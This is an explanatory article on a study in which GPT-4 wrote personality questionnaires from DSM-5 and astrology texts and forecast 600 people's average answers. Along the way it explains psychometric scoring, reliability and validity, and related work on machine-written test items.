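# GPT-4's advance predictions of how 600 people would answer personality questionnaires

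## What a personality questionnaire measures and how a forecast of its answers is scored

In August 2026, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported in the journal *iScience* that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written two personality questionnaires and forecast the average answer to each question, as well as the correlations between questions. Then 600 people filled in the questionnaires. Their answers agreed well with both kinds of forecast, according to the publisher's announcement, which is reproduced in TherapyToronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*.

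### Items and the five-point scale

A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, and a scale, usually of five points, on which people mark how much they agree with each one. On the form in PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, an entry in a catalogue of standard research measures, every item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and 1 stands for "strongly disagree", 3 for "neither disagree nor agree" and 5 for "strongly agree".

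GPT-4 wrote one of its questionnaires from passages of the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. The section on paranoid personality disorder yielded the items "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people". A distrustful person will tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second. If the trait being measured is distrust, the second item is called reverse-worded, because agreeing with it indicates less of the trait. Before psychologists add up a person's answers, they subtract each answer to a reverse-worded item from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes a 4.

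Questionnaires include reverse-worded items because some people agree with almost any statement, a habit psychologists call acquiescence or yea-saying. Someone who marks 5 for every statement would look extremely suspicious on a questionnaire with only suspicion items. If a suspicion item is paired with a reverse-scored trust item, the same person scores 5 and 1, which average to an unremarkable 3. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, report small but systematic traces of acquiescence even in a well-tested questionnaire.

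Answers also depend on social desirability, which is how good or bad it looks to agree with an item. The psychologist Dean Peabody used sets of four words, such as "generous", "thrifty", "extravagant" and "stingy", to separate desirability from the content of a trait. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe people who hold on to their money, but only "thrifty" is a compliment.

### Averages and correlations

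Suppose five people answer the two DSM-based items as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Person | "often suspects others' motives" | "finds it easy to trust people" | Trust item after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Emre | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Item mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The item mean is the average of a column. On average, these five people are neutral about suspecting others, and they mostly say they trust easily.

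The inter-item correlation, written r, measures whether people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation at all. To compute it, take each person's distance from the item mean. For the suspicion item the distances are 1, −1, 2, −2 and 0; for the trust item before reversal they are 0, 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiply the two distances for each person and add up the products, which gives −5. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

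r = −5 / √(10 × 4) = −0.79

So the more suspicious people in this group trust less easily. Reversal changes the correlation from −0.79 to 0.79. Five people are far too few for a real study. If Ben had marked 2 instead of 5 for the trust item, r before reversal would have been −0.28, whereas a single answer among 600 people would hardly change it.

The mean and the correlation measure different things. If all five people had marked 4 for the trust item, its mean would still be 4.0, but we couldn't calculate its correlation with anything because the answers wouldn't vary.

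### From items to traits

One item is a poor measure of a trait, because people misread it or have some private reason for their answer. Psychologists therefore add up several items into a scale and check whether the items belong together. Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale correlate with each other, and the usual measure of it is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

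Here k is the number of items, and the variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by the number of people minus one. If items rise and fall together, the variance of the total scores is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. In the invented example, the variances are 2.5 for the suspicion item and 1 for the trust item. The totals after reversal are 6, 3, 8, 2 and 6, with a variance of 6. Alpha is then 2 × (1 − 3.5/6), or 0.83. A researcher who forgot to reverse the trust item would get totals with a variance of only 1 and an alpha of −5, a nonsensical value that would reveal the mistake.

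Alpha also increases with the number of items. When all items have the same variance and an average correlation of 0.3, two items give an alpha of 0.46 and nine give 0.79. A scale with many items can therefore have a respectable alpha even if the correlations between them are modest.

Alpha describes one scale at a time. A questionnaire with 44 items has 946 pairs of items, each with its own correlation. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for all these correlations. The result is the questionnaire's factor structure. Each item has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the item and the factor if the factors are uncorrelated.

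In an exploratory factor analysis, the software uses the answers to find which items group together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the grouping in advance and tests whether the observed correlations are compatible with it. If two items belong to the same factor, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, the model implies a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between them. If they belong to two factors that correlate at 0.2, the implied correlation is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.08. The software chooses the loadings that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, and fit statistics summarise the remaining gaps. If many items assigned to different traits correlate at 0.5, no choice of loadings will make the model fit, and the intended grouping is wrong.

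### The Big Five and the lexical hypothesis

Most personality research now groups traits into five broad factors, called the Big Five. Extraversion distinguishes talkative, assertive people from reserved ones. Agreeableness contrasts kindness and trust with hostility, and conscientiousness contrasts organisation with carelessness. Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, and openness covers imagination and curiosity. The factors are called "big" because each summarises many narrower traits, and researchers don't claim that people differ in only five ways.

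The five factors were derived from dictionary words that describe personality. This approach rests on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with each other will end up as single words in their language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg's 1993 history of the field, traces the hypothesis to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. If it is right, a list of personality words is a rough inventory of personality, and the way people apply the words shows which traits tend to occur together.

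In 1934 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had 1,300 raters each think of someone they knew well and underline, in a list of 60 common adjectives, the ones they might use to describe that person. Five factors could account for the correlations among the adjectives, but Thurstone did not pursue the finding. Two years later Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found almost 18,000 terms in an unabridged English dictionary for telling one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell took the 4,500 that named traits and reduced them to 35 variables, because factor analysis by hand was so laborious. He extracted a dozen factors, but others who analysed the same variables could replicate only five. One of these researchers, John Digman, had believed there were at least ten factors until he found clerical errors in Cattell's tables while preparing a class in 1978. He also saw that different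 studies agreed only when the analysis stopped at five.

The five factors might therefore have been a by-product of Cattell's selection. Goldberg tested this by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and he found the same five factors. The fifth is the least settled. Researchers have labelled it culture, intellect and openness in turn, and in Dutch it leans towards unconventionality and rebelliousness. A more general worry is that a dictionary records what ordinary speakers found worth naming, which may not include everything that matters about a person.

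The Big Five Inventory (BFI), which the 600 people also filled in, came directly out of this work. It began with about 100 adjectives central to the five factors (Soto and John, 2016). Its 44 items expand such adjectives into short phrases, because people answer bare adjectives less consistently. "Original", for instance, became "Is original, comes up with new ideas". Each trait has eight to ten items, and its score is the sum of the answers after reversing the answers to reverse-worded items (University of Wisconsin, *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*).

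The published figures for the BFI illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One index of it is alpha, which lies between .75 and .90 for the BFI scales in American and Canadian samples. Another is the correlation between people's scores when they take the test twice, which John and colleagues put at .85 on average over three months.

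Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, and reliability does not guarantee it. Nine rewordings of "often suspects others' motives" would have a high alpha but would be a bad test of depression. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the scale. John and colleagues compared people's BFI scores with ratings of the same people by three peers. The correlations ranged from .47 for conscientiousness to .67 for extraversion, with an average of .55. Correlations between different traits, such as a person's own extraversion score and peers' ratings of their agreeableness, averaged only .09. This is decent evidence that the scales measure something other people can see, though it leaves plenty of room for disagreement between people and their peers.

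The BFI is a sensible choice for a comparison with two newly written questionnaires, though the announcement of the August 2026 study slightly overstates its standing by calling it the most validated personality questionnaire to date. John, who helped create the BFI, wrote with Naumann and Soto in 2008 that no single Big Five instrument was the gold standard, and that the best-validated questionnaires were the NEO inventories, a competing family of tests.

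### What a language model could learn about people

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text from books, websites and social media to predict the next word. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the program's prediction with the word that follows and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time.

Much of that text is about people. In a novel, a character who reads every kindness as a trick is unlikely to hand a stranger the house keys later, and forum complaints about a jealous ex also follow patterns. A program that predicts such passages well has to reflect in its numbers that suspicion and easy trust seldom occur in the same person. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, write that bodies of text contain "sediments" of their many authors' personalities, values and biases, which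 models pick up in training.

If language has absorbed the important differences between people, as the lexical hypothesis holds, then a program built on the statistics of language should contain information about those differences. Abdurahman, Vu and colleagues (2023) make this point in *A Deep Learning Approach to Personality Assessment*. They tested it with an older kind of language model that turns each item into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. To predict a person's answer to a new item, one of their methods averages that person's answers to the items nearest in meaning. The predictions were about as accurate as those of human judges paid for accuracy. However, they started from real answers to other items, while GPT-4 had to forecast without seeing anyone's answers to the new questionnaires.

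Monsa made a similar argument about GPT-4 in an interview with The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists*, suggesting that language models may have learned the structure of personality "as a natural byproduct of their training", without lessons in psychology. It seems doubtful that they had no such lessons, because the web is full of psychology textbooks, copies of the BFI and papers that report average scores, and a model could have picked up some of the theory directly. Using newly written items helps, since nobody had yet published answers to them, but a model may still have absorbed information about similar items. Monsa also expects weaker results in other languages and cultures, because the training text was mostly English and Western.

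In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as an open question whether any of this amounts to understanding people, but a forecast can be right or wrong whatever the answer.

The study used GPT-4, though the announcement mostly uses the name ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's chat service. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by December 2026 it was several generations old, so the study's results are about an early model. TechRadar's August 2026 news story, *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, links to an article on how OpenAI had retired the last of the GPT-4 models.

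### Scoring a forecast

GPT-4 made population-level forecasts, which predict the averages and correlations of a group's answers rather than any particular person's answers. To score the forecast averages, researchers list each item's predicted mean and actual mean, then compute the correlation between the two lists. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with Ana and Ben, but each row is now an item instead of a person. For the inter-item correlations, each row is a pair of items, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual correlations. According to TechRadar, GPT-4's scores were between 0.69 and 0.85.

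A correlation measures whether a forecast gets the pattern of the answers right, not their level. Suppose three items have true means of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the forecasts are 3, 3.5 and 4. The correlation is 1, although the first forecast is a full point too high. The average error does measure such misses, and here it is half a point.

Some of the pattern may also be easy to predict. A forecaster who knew nothing about personality but could tell a compliment from an insult would probably place many item means in roughly the right order, because people prefer to agree with flattering statements. A questionnaire that mixes ordinary and reverse-worded items produces both positive and negative correlations between items, and getting the signs right is enough to earn a good part of the score. This can be difficult for a language model, and Li and colleagues list inconsistent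 handling of reverse-worded items as a known weakness. Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation between two items reflects only their overlap in meaning.

Even an excellent forecast score does not show that the questionnaire is valid. If everybody marks 4 for an item, its mean is easy to forecast, but the item cannot tell people apart. TechRadar reports that Monsa, Zohar and Arzy themselves caution that predicting average responses does not establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

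## The two questionnaires GPT-4 wrote, and what 600 people's answers showed about them

### Two source texts

Monsa, Zohar and Arzy wanted two texts that describe personality in detail but differ greatly in scientific standing. They chose excerpts from the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and an astrology textbook. GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from each, and the 600 participants answered both along with the BFI. Monsa, a postdoctoral researcher in medical neurosciences, told The Jerusalem Post that the research had begun about three years earlier, which would explain the choice of a model as old as GPT-4.

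Each text has its own way of grouping people.

| Text | Group | Members | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 | Cluster A | paranoid, schizoid and schizotypal personality disorders | odd or eccentric |
| DSM-5 | Cluster B | antisocial, borderline, histrionic and narcissistic personality disorders | dramatic, emotional or erratic |
| DSM-5 | Cluster C | avoidant, dependent and obsessive-compulsive personality disorders | anxious or fearful |
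| Astrology | Fire | Aries, Leo, Sagittarius | bold, energetic |
| Astrology | Earth | Taurus, Virgo, Capricorn | practical, steady |
| Astrology | Air | Gemini, Libra, Aquarius | sociable, quick-witted |
| Astrology | Water | Cancer, Scorpio, Pisces | emotional, intuitive |

A personality disorder is a lasting pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that causes distress or interferes with ordinary life. Psychiatrists who follow the DSM-5 normally treat it as something a patient either has or doesn't have. To be diagnosed with paranoid personality disorder, for example, a patient must meet at least four of seven criteria. Monsa and colleagues instead assumed, as many personality researchers do, that a disorder is the far end of a trait everybody has to some degree. On that assumption, it makes sense to ask people who have never seen a psychiatrist to respond to statements about suspicion.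 The three clusters are looser groupings of disorders that look alike to clinicians, and the manual's editors concede that research has not consistently supported them.

Astrologers assign everyone one of twelve signs by date of birth, and each sign belongs to one of the four elements. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the astrology questionnaire was a negative control, a case in which researchers expect to find nothing. If they find something anyway, their method is probably producing the result. If GPT-4 tended to write items so alike that any group of them would look consistent, the fire items would be as consistent with one another as the Cluster C items, and the consistency of the DSM-5 questionnaire would reflect GPT-4's writing habits rather than anything about people.

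The astrology questionnaire works as a control for the groupings but much less well for the items. Astrology books are full of descriptions of people, so there was little reason to expect every statement in the questionnaire to be worthless. The comparison tests whether people who agree with one fire statement also tend to agree with the others, whatever their own sign, so it doesn't require birth dates.

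### How well the groupings held up

The DSM-5 questionnaire had high internal consistency within its clusters, similar to the BFI's, according to the Cell Press announcement on TherapyToronto. People who described themselves as avoidant, for instance, also tended to describe themselves as dependent. The astrology questionnaire had weak internal consistency. Monsa said the traits that the textbook groups under the element fire "don't actually go together in real population".

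TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, a second story from that site, calls the consistency of the DSM-5 questionnaire "decent" rather than high. Neither the announcement nor TechRadar gives the alphas, the number of items or how the team recruited the 600 people, so it is hard to tell which description is more accurate.

Astrologers' descriptions of the elements explain why the elements failed. They usually describe fire signs as bold, generous and short-tempered. In Big Five terms, boldness belongs mostly to extraversion and generosity to agreeableness, while a short temper suggests neuroticism and low agreeableness. Someone's answer to the boldness item therefore does little to predict their answer to the temper item, and may better predict their answer to a sociability item that the textbook lists under air.

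The answers regrouped in roughly this way. TechRadar reports that the astrology items did not keep their elemental structure and instead formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions. This is probably the most informative result about the astrology questionnaire, because it shows that the answers were not random even though they did not follow the textbook's structure.

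The good result for the DSM-5 clusters is also open to doubt, because part of the difference in consistency may come from how repetitive the two source texts are. The manual's criteria for paranoid personality disorder are nearly all about distrust, whereas a page on Leo mixes several traits to make a rounded character. If GPT-4 turned each passage into items, the DSM-5 items would resemble each other more from the start. The negative control can't rule this out, because the texts differ in repetitiveness as well as in scientific grounding.

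TechRadar reports that in confirmatory factor analysis, the BFI came closest to its expected structure, and the models for the two new questionnaires, DSM-5 and astrology, fitted less well. The weaker fit is unsurprising for the astrology questionnaire. It is also compatible with the DSM-5 questionnaire's high internal consistency, because a scale can have a good alpha even when its factor model fits badly.

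Here is an invented example. A Cluster C scale has four items on avoidance, four on dependency and four on perfectionism. Items on the same disorder correlate at 0.5, and items on different disorders at 0.2. Of the 66 pairs, 18 are on the same disorder and 48 are not, so the average correlation is 0.28. If all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on this average and the number of items:

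α = 12 × 0.28 / (1 + 11 × 0.28) = 0.82

That value is respectable, but a model with a single Cluster C factor fits badly because the scale would be measuring three related things. The model implies a correlation of about 0.28 for every pair of items, which is much too low for two avoidance items and somewhat too high for an avoidance item and a perfectionism item.

Something like this may have happened with the DSM-5 questionnaire, although there are other possibilities, such as items that correlate strongly with a cluster they don't belong to. It is also a little unfair to hold a new questionnaire to the standard of the BFI, which psychologists had refined over years of use. A first draft normally contains items that its writers later discard.

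### Depression, anxiety and well-being

The researchers also tested whether the questionnaires could predict what they call life outcomes, including depression, anxiety and well-being. In this kind of research, "predict" usually means only that the scores are statistically related to the outcome, and participants may well report both on the same day.

The published accounts disagree about the results. According to the announcement on TherapyToronto, both questionnaires predicted such outcomes at levels comparable to the BFI. TechRadar also reports comparable performance across many outcomes, but adds that the astrology measures did worse for mental health. Depression and anxiety are the most obvious mental-health outcomes, so both accounts can be right only if "comparable" is used very loosely. Columbia Gorge News carries a news-agency story that agrees with the announcement, but follows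 it too closely to count as independent evidence.

TechRadar's version seems more likely to be correct. Its story includes findings missing from the announcement, such as the factor-model results, so its writer probably worked from the journal article. The difference also fits the source texts, since a manual of mental disorders often describes feeling inadequate, empty or afraid, while an astrology writer has more reason to keep readers cheerful.

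This same closeness makes the DSM-5 questionnaire's success less impressive. An item about feeling inadequate is almost certain to correlate with a depression questionnaire's item about feeling worthless. The BFI has this problem too, since one of its neuroticism items is "Is depressed, blue". A stricter test would be to predict something other than people's descriptions of themselves, such as later treatment or a clinician's judgement.

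Even so, the astrology questionnaire predicted a good deal for a questionnaire whose groupings had failed. An astrologer who writes that people born in early July are moody is claiming both that moodiness is a trait worth mentioning and that it depends on the date of birth. The first claim can still be true if the second is entirely false. When GPT-4 turns the sentence into a statement such as "my moods change easily", it removes the birthday and leaves an ordinary neuroticism item, which works as well as if a psychologist had written it.

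A scale with no internal consistency can still predict something. For example, a hypothetical water scale has four items that are uncorrelated with each other, so its alpha is 0. One item, "worries a lot", correlates at 0.4 with an anxiety questionnaire, and the other three don't correlate with it at all. If we add up the four answers, the total correlates with anxiety at only 0.4/√4, or 0.2, because the three irrelevant items dilute the useful one. A statistical model that weights each item separately can give the irrelevant ones no weight and recover the full 0.4.

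So the result depends partly on whether the researchers used the totals for each element or let a model weight the items, which isn't clear from the announcement. Either way, good prediction from the astrology questionnaire would not be evidence for astrology. Monsa expects the method to work just as well with other pseudoscientific texts, and gave The Jerusalem Post the example of a book about reading personality from handwriting.

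The announcement's explanation is that GPT-4 extracted the personality-relevant content from the two texts. That is plausible, but GPT-4 could also have drawn much of the useful content from its training and taken little more than a theme from the astrology book.

### Questions from an oven manual

The researchers gave GPT-4 the manual for a Bosch oven and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*, neither of which contained explicit information about personality. TechRadar reports that GPT-4 still produced items that resembled a personality questionnaire. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the team had also tried menus and the organisation of a kitchen.

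An oven manual is a better negative control than an astrology textbook for testing where the items come from, because it contains no theory of personality. Any traits in the items GPT-4 wrote from the manual must have come from its training and the request for a questionnaire. GPT-4 may therefore also have added traits of its own when it worked from the DSM-5 and the astrology textbook, although the oven test doesn't show how many.

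The items from unrelated texts could be semantically weak, narrow or poorly connected, according to TechRadar. An invented example is "I read all the instructions before I use a new appliance". It is grammatical, can be answered on a five-point scale and sounds like a measure of conscientiousness, but it asks about only one situation. Someone could be careless with appliances and meticulous at work, or read the instructions because they are afraid of gas. Ten statements like this might measure how people behave in the kitchen rather than how conscientious they are in general.

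TechRadar doesn't mention any respondents for the oven and landscape items, so the verdict on them seems to rest on their wording. Some might have worked in practice, for the same reason that some astrology items did. GPT-4 wrote items even when the source text was unsuitable, so a user who gave it a poor source would still get a tidy list of statements, and would need data or expert judgement to find out that something was wrong.

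### Other questionnaires written by machines

Language models were writing personality items before GPT-4. In a 2022 project, *The AI-IP*, Hernandez and Nie trained GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor, on existing items and had it produce a million new ones. To make this pool searchable, they trained another model, BERT, to estimate from the text of two items how strongly people's answers to them would correlate. A researcher supplies a few items for a trait, and the software finds others in the pool that should correlate with them. A further model helps to balance the topics so that an extraversion scale, for example, isn't only about parties.

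Hernandez and Nie report that the resulting scales matched those psychologists had developed by traditional methods in reliability, validity and factor-model fit. In their procedure, a human expert first decides what to measure and writes or chooses the initial items, whereas in the GPT-4 study, GPT-4 had to find the traits in a text.

In Virginia Tech's *Using artificial intelligence to gain insights into personality*, Hernandez says that when people see the machine's items next to real ones, they "just can't tell the difference". That comparison is a fair test of how fluent the items are, but a poor test of how well they measure. In *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026) describe a study of university exams by Cummins and colleagues, in which lecturers rated multiple-choice questions from a language model as about equal in quality to questions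 written by humans. The students' answers showed that the model's questions were easier and separated strong students from weak ones less well.

Sorting the items can also take people a lot of time. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues describe an earlier project by Götz and colleagues, in which four expert psychologists read thousands of items GPT-2 had written for a Big Five questionnaire and a new wanderlust scale, and kept fewer than a hundred. The best items were as good as an expert's, but finding them took almost as much work as writing a questionnaire by hand.

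AI-GENIE is meant to automate the sorting before anyone answers a question. A language model first writes at least 60 items for a trait, covering several attributes, which for neuroticism are anxious, depressed, insecure and emotional. Another model converts each item into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers like the ones in Abdurahman and colleagues' study. The software then links items with similar embeddings in a network and looks for clusters.

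Next, the software removes near-duplicates, such as "I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in large gatherings". It keeps the item from each pair that is less similar to the rest of the pool. In the last stage, it redraws the network 100 times from resampled data and discards any item that lands in its usual cluster fewer than 75 times. It discarded "I make myself known at parties", for example, which was supposed to indicate assertiveness but sometimes landed in the friendliness cluster. The software repeats both stages until it has nothing left to remove.

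Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues ran this procedure on nearly half a million items from five language models. They scored how well the clusters matched the attributes the prompts had asked for, on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o at its default setting, the average score rose from 83 before the sorting to 94 after it. The weakest condition, Llama 3 at its most random setting, went from 51 to 71. These scores depend only on the items' wording. A high score is a good sign, but it doesn't establish that anxious people will agree with the anxious-sounding items.

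Each of the five models wrote a Big Five questionnaire, which AI-GENIE cut to between 28 and 35 items. About 1,000 people in the United States answered each questionnaire, for a total of 4,964. In all five sets of answers, the items formed five groups that corresponded to the Big Five traits. Every item in the questionnaires by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 fell into the intended group. One of Mixtral's items fell into the wrong group, as did two of Llama 3's, both openness items that grouped with the neuroticism items. In confirmatory factor analysis, the questionnaires fitted about as well as the BFI.

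This result is better than the DSM-5 questionnaire's, but AI-GENIE's task was easier. The Big Five are widely discussed in the psychological literature, and the prompts named the attributes and included examples of good items. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues acknowledge that the fame of the Big Five is a limitation, so they also tried a newer subject, anxiety about AI. Average scores for that subject were between 88 and 100 after sorting, but the researchers didn't collect any answers for it.

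Kopka and colleagues have since used AI-GENIE to develop a scale of trust in health advice from AI. Experts and laypeople checked the items, and the team tested the scale on 385 people in the UK. The final ten items had an alpha of 0.95, and their scores were more closely related to people's reliance on AI advice than scores on an older scale were. An alpha that high implies an average correlation of roughly 0.66 between the items, so some may be near-paraphrases of each other.

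The 4,964 people who answered the AI-GENIE questionnaires were asked only the new items and demographic questions, so it is unknown whether the scores predict depression or anything else. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues are careful to use "validation" only for a questionnaire's internal structure. GPT-4's DSM-5 and astrology questionnaires have a messier structure, but there is some evidence that their scores relate to people's lives.

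Another weakness of the automatic sorting is that the items it selects can depend heavily on the embedding model. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, had two language models write 32,000 Big Five items, then used a similar procedure with five different embedding models to produce 40-item candidate questionnaires for experts to review. When only the embedding model changed, two candidate questionnaires typically had 6 of their 40 items in common. If each questionnaire had taken two of the 20 items on each attribute at random, the average overlap would have been 4.

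This undermines the idea that the software finds the best items. It doesn't show that the selected items were bad, because a pool of competent items may contain many equally good questionnaires, and Brooks did not give any of them to respondents. Brooks also found cases where the clusters matched the intended attributes better after the sorting, even though every item on one attribute was gone. A neuroticism scale could lose all its items on insecurity this way while its score improved.

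Questionnaires written by psychologists run the same risk, because near-identical items raise internal consistency but cover less of the trait. In *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Barends and de Vries (2025) had ChatGPT write a 24-item questionnaire for the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. They then tested whether it could revise the items to improve either internal consistency or content validity (how well the items represent the trait).

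### From questionnaire to clinic

Monsa hopes that questionnaires like these will help patients. "I'm sure it'll eventually be used for diagnosis or even treatment", she told The Jerusalem Post, but she said psychologists must analyse and validate the method first. She expects it to be much cheaper than present methods and especially helpful where trained psychologists are scarce. She acknowledges that a language model could write items that are culturally biased, stigmatising or psychologically misleading.

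The 600 people's answers don't support the bolder claim in the announcement on TherapyToronto, which presents the results as proof that language models let researchers create questionnaires from any source material and directly test their validity for clinical use. The professional standards that Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues follow distinguish five kinds of evidence for a test, and the study mainly offers two: the internal structure of the questionnaires and their relation to other measures. Researchers would still need experts to judge whether the items cover the disorders properly, interviews to establish how people understand the statements, and studies of what happens to patients because of their scores.

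A diagnostic test also needs a threshold, which a correlation with depression scores doesn't provide. Researchers would have to give the questionnaire to people whom clinicians had independently assessed, then count the errors. Even a good test can make many. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have a disorder, and a questionnaire correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It will flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980, so about five in six of the people it flags would not have it. Clinicians could identify these errors by interviewing the people flagged, but Monsa sees the greatest need in places with too few clinicians. Many of these places also have other languages and cultures, for which Monsa expects weaker results, so a validation study in the United States or Israel would not be enough.

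## GPT-4's forecasts of the 600 people's answers

### Four correlations

The announcement describes GPT-4's forecasts as highly accurate but gives no figures. TechRadar reports four:

| Questionnaire | What GPT-4 forecast | Correlation between forecast and actual values | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 | item means | 0.71 | 50% |
| Astrology | item means | 0.85 | 72% |
| DSM-5 | inter-item correlations | 0.74 | 55% |
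| Astrology | inter-item correlations | 0.69 | 48% |

The items GPT-4 predicted would have the highest average scores tended to have the highest actual averages. When it predicted a strong positive correlation between two items, people who agreed with one usually tended to agree with the other.

Shared variance is the square of the correlation. It is the fraction of the differences between the actual values, measured as variance, that a straight line through the forecasts accounts for. Suppose the actual item means have a standard deviation of half a point, which is roughly their typical distance from the overall average. Someone who guessed the overall average for every item would typically miss by 0.5. Someone who had GPT-4's forecasts and the best possible line for converting them into answers would typically miss by

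0.5 × √(1 − 0.71²) = 0.35

for the DSM-5 items and by 0.26 for the astrology items. So a correlation of 0.85 cuts the typical miss by about half, and one of 0.71 cuts it by about 30%. GPT-4's own misses may have been larger, because nobody can draw the best line without knowing the actual answers.

Chance variation among the 600 people explains very little of the remaining error. If the answers to an item have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 600 answers typically lies within about 0.04 points of the population average. A forecaster who predicted the population averages exactly would therefore have scored above 0.99 for the item means.

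### Why 0.85 doesn't mean 85% correct

TechRadar's list of highlights gives the scores for the item means as "0.71 accuracy" and "0.85 accuracy". These figures are correlations between GPT-4's forecasts and the participants' averages, as the same article correctly describes them further down. The 0.85 doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 85% of the astrology answers right. Nobody counted right and wrong answers, and a forecast of 3.4 for an item with an actual mean of 3.6 is neither simply right nor simply wrong.

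Because a correlation ignores the overall level of a forecast, it can even rank two forecasts in the opposite order from their errors. Here are two invented forecasts for the same four items:

| Item | Actual mean | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Correlation with actual means | | 1.0 | 0.6 |
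| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Forecast A is one point too low on every item, so it puts all four averages on the "disagree" side of the scale, although people on average leaned towards agreeing. Its correlation is still 1, whereas forecast B is never off by more than 0.2 but has a correlation of only 0.6. TechRadar doesn't report GPT-4's average error, so it isn't clear whether its forecasts were more like A or B.

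A researcher who wants to drop the items almost everybody will agree with needs GPT-4 to predict the level of agreement correctly. Predicting the order of the items correctly is enough to tell which of two wordings people will find easier to accept.

The forecasts also don't predict any individual's answers. Suppose all 600 people in one town mark 3 for "finds it easy to trust people", while in another town 300 mark 1 and 300 mark 5. The mean is 3 in both towns, so a forecast of 3 is exactly right for both. As a guess about individuals, it is right for everyone in the first town and two points off for everyone in the second.

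The forecast correlations don't identify anyone either. If Ana and Ben swapped their completed questionnaires, every item mean and inter-item correlation would stay the same, and so would GPT-4's four scores. Even a perfect forecast of all these numbers wouldn't show which of the two is the suspicious one. TechRadar's headline that ChatGPT is "now predicting human thoughts" is therefore a serious overstatement. When The Jerusalem Post asked how the model could know people's answers in advance, Monsa correctly said that "it wasn't one person, but a population-level response".

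### New items and repeated runs

Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that GPT-4 couldn't have seen the answers before forecasting them, because the questionnaires did not exist on the internet, where its training text came from. The team also ran the forecast several times and got very similar results each time.

GPT-4 could not simply have copied published averages, because the items were new. The repeated runs also rule out luck as the explanation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single run might have come out unusually well.

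Repetition can't reveal an error that GPT-4 makes every time, though. If its forecasts for items about trust are always half a point too high, ten runs will all produce the same wrong numbers. Monsa's account also doesn't make clear whether the team varied the wording of the request, which would have been a harder test than repeating it.

Similar published items may still have helped GPT-4. Its "finds it easy to trust people" nearly paraphrases the BFI item "is generally trusting". Psychologists have also written questionnaires about the traits behind personality disorders for decades, so GPT-4 could have based many of its forecasts on old items with similar meanings.

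GPT-4 may have drawn on published averages for similar items, which would be proper, since a human psychologist would do the same. Researchers could test this by measuring how similar each new item is to the nearest published one. If the forecasts are just as accurate for items that don't closely resemble any published item, GPT-4 probably didn't depend on published averages.

Writing the items itself may also have helped GPT-4. Language models tend to produce typical sentences, and answers to typical statements may be easier to forecast than answers to odd ones. The four scores therefore don't measure how well GPT-4 would forecast answers to new items written by people.

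### People agree with what looks good

A forecaster can predict the average answer to each questionnaire item surprisingly well just by knowing that people prefer to agree with flattering statements. In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable various traits were, and another group say whether the traits described them. The first group's ratings correlated very highly with how often the second group claimed each trait.

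In *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, Pedregon (2008) repeated this with more recent questionnaires. She used the NEO-FFI, a short Big Five test, and 59 random items from the SNAP, a questionnaire about the traits involved in personality disorders. She randomly assigned 286 participants to four groups. One group rated how desirable the items were. The second judged how true the items were of themselves, the third of their friends and family, and the fourth of people in general.

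Desirability correlated with self-descriptions at 0.86 for the SNAP items and 0.81 for the NEO-FFI items. The correlations were nearly as high for descriptions of friends and family (0.83 and 0.80), but below 0.45 for descriptions of people in general. So people describe their friends and family almost as flatteringly as themselves, but people in general much less so.

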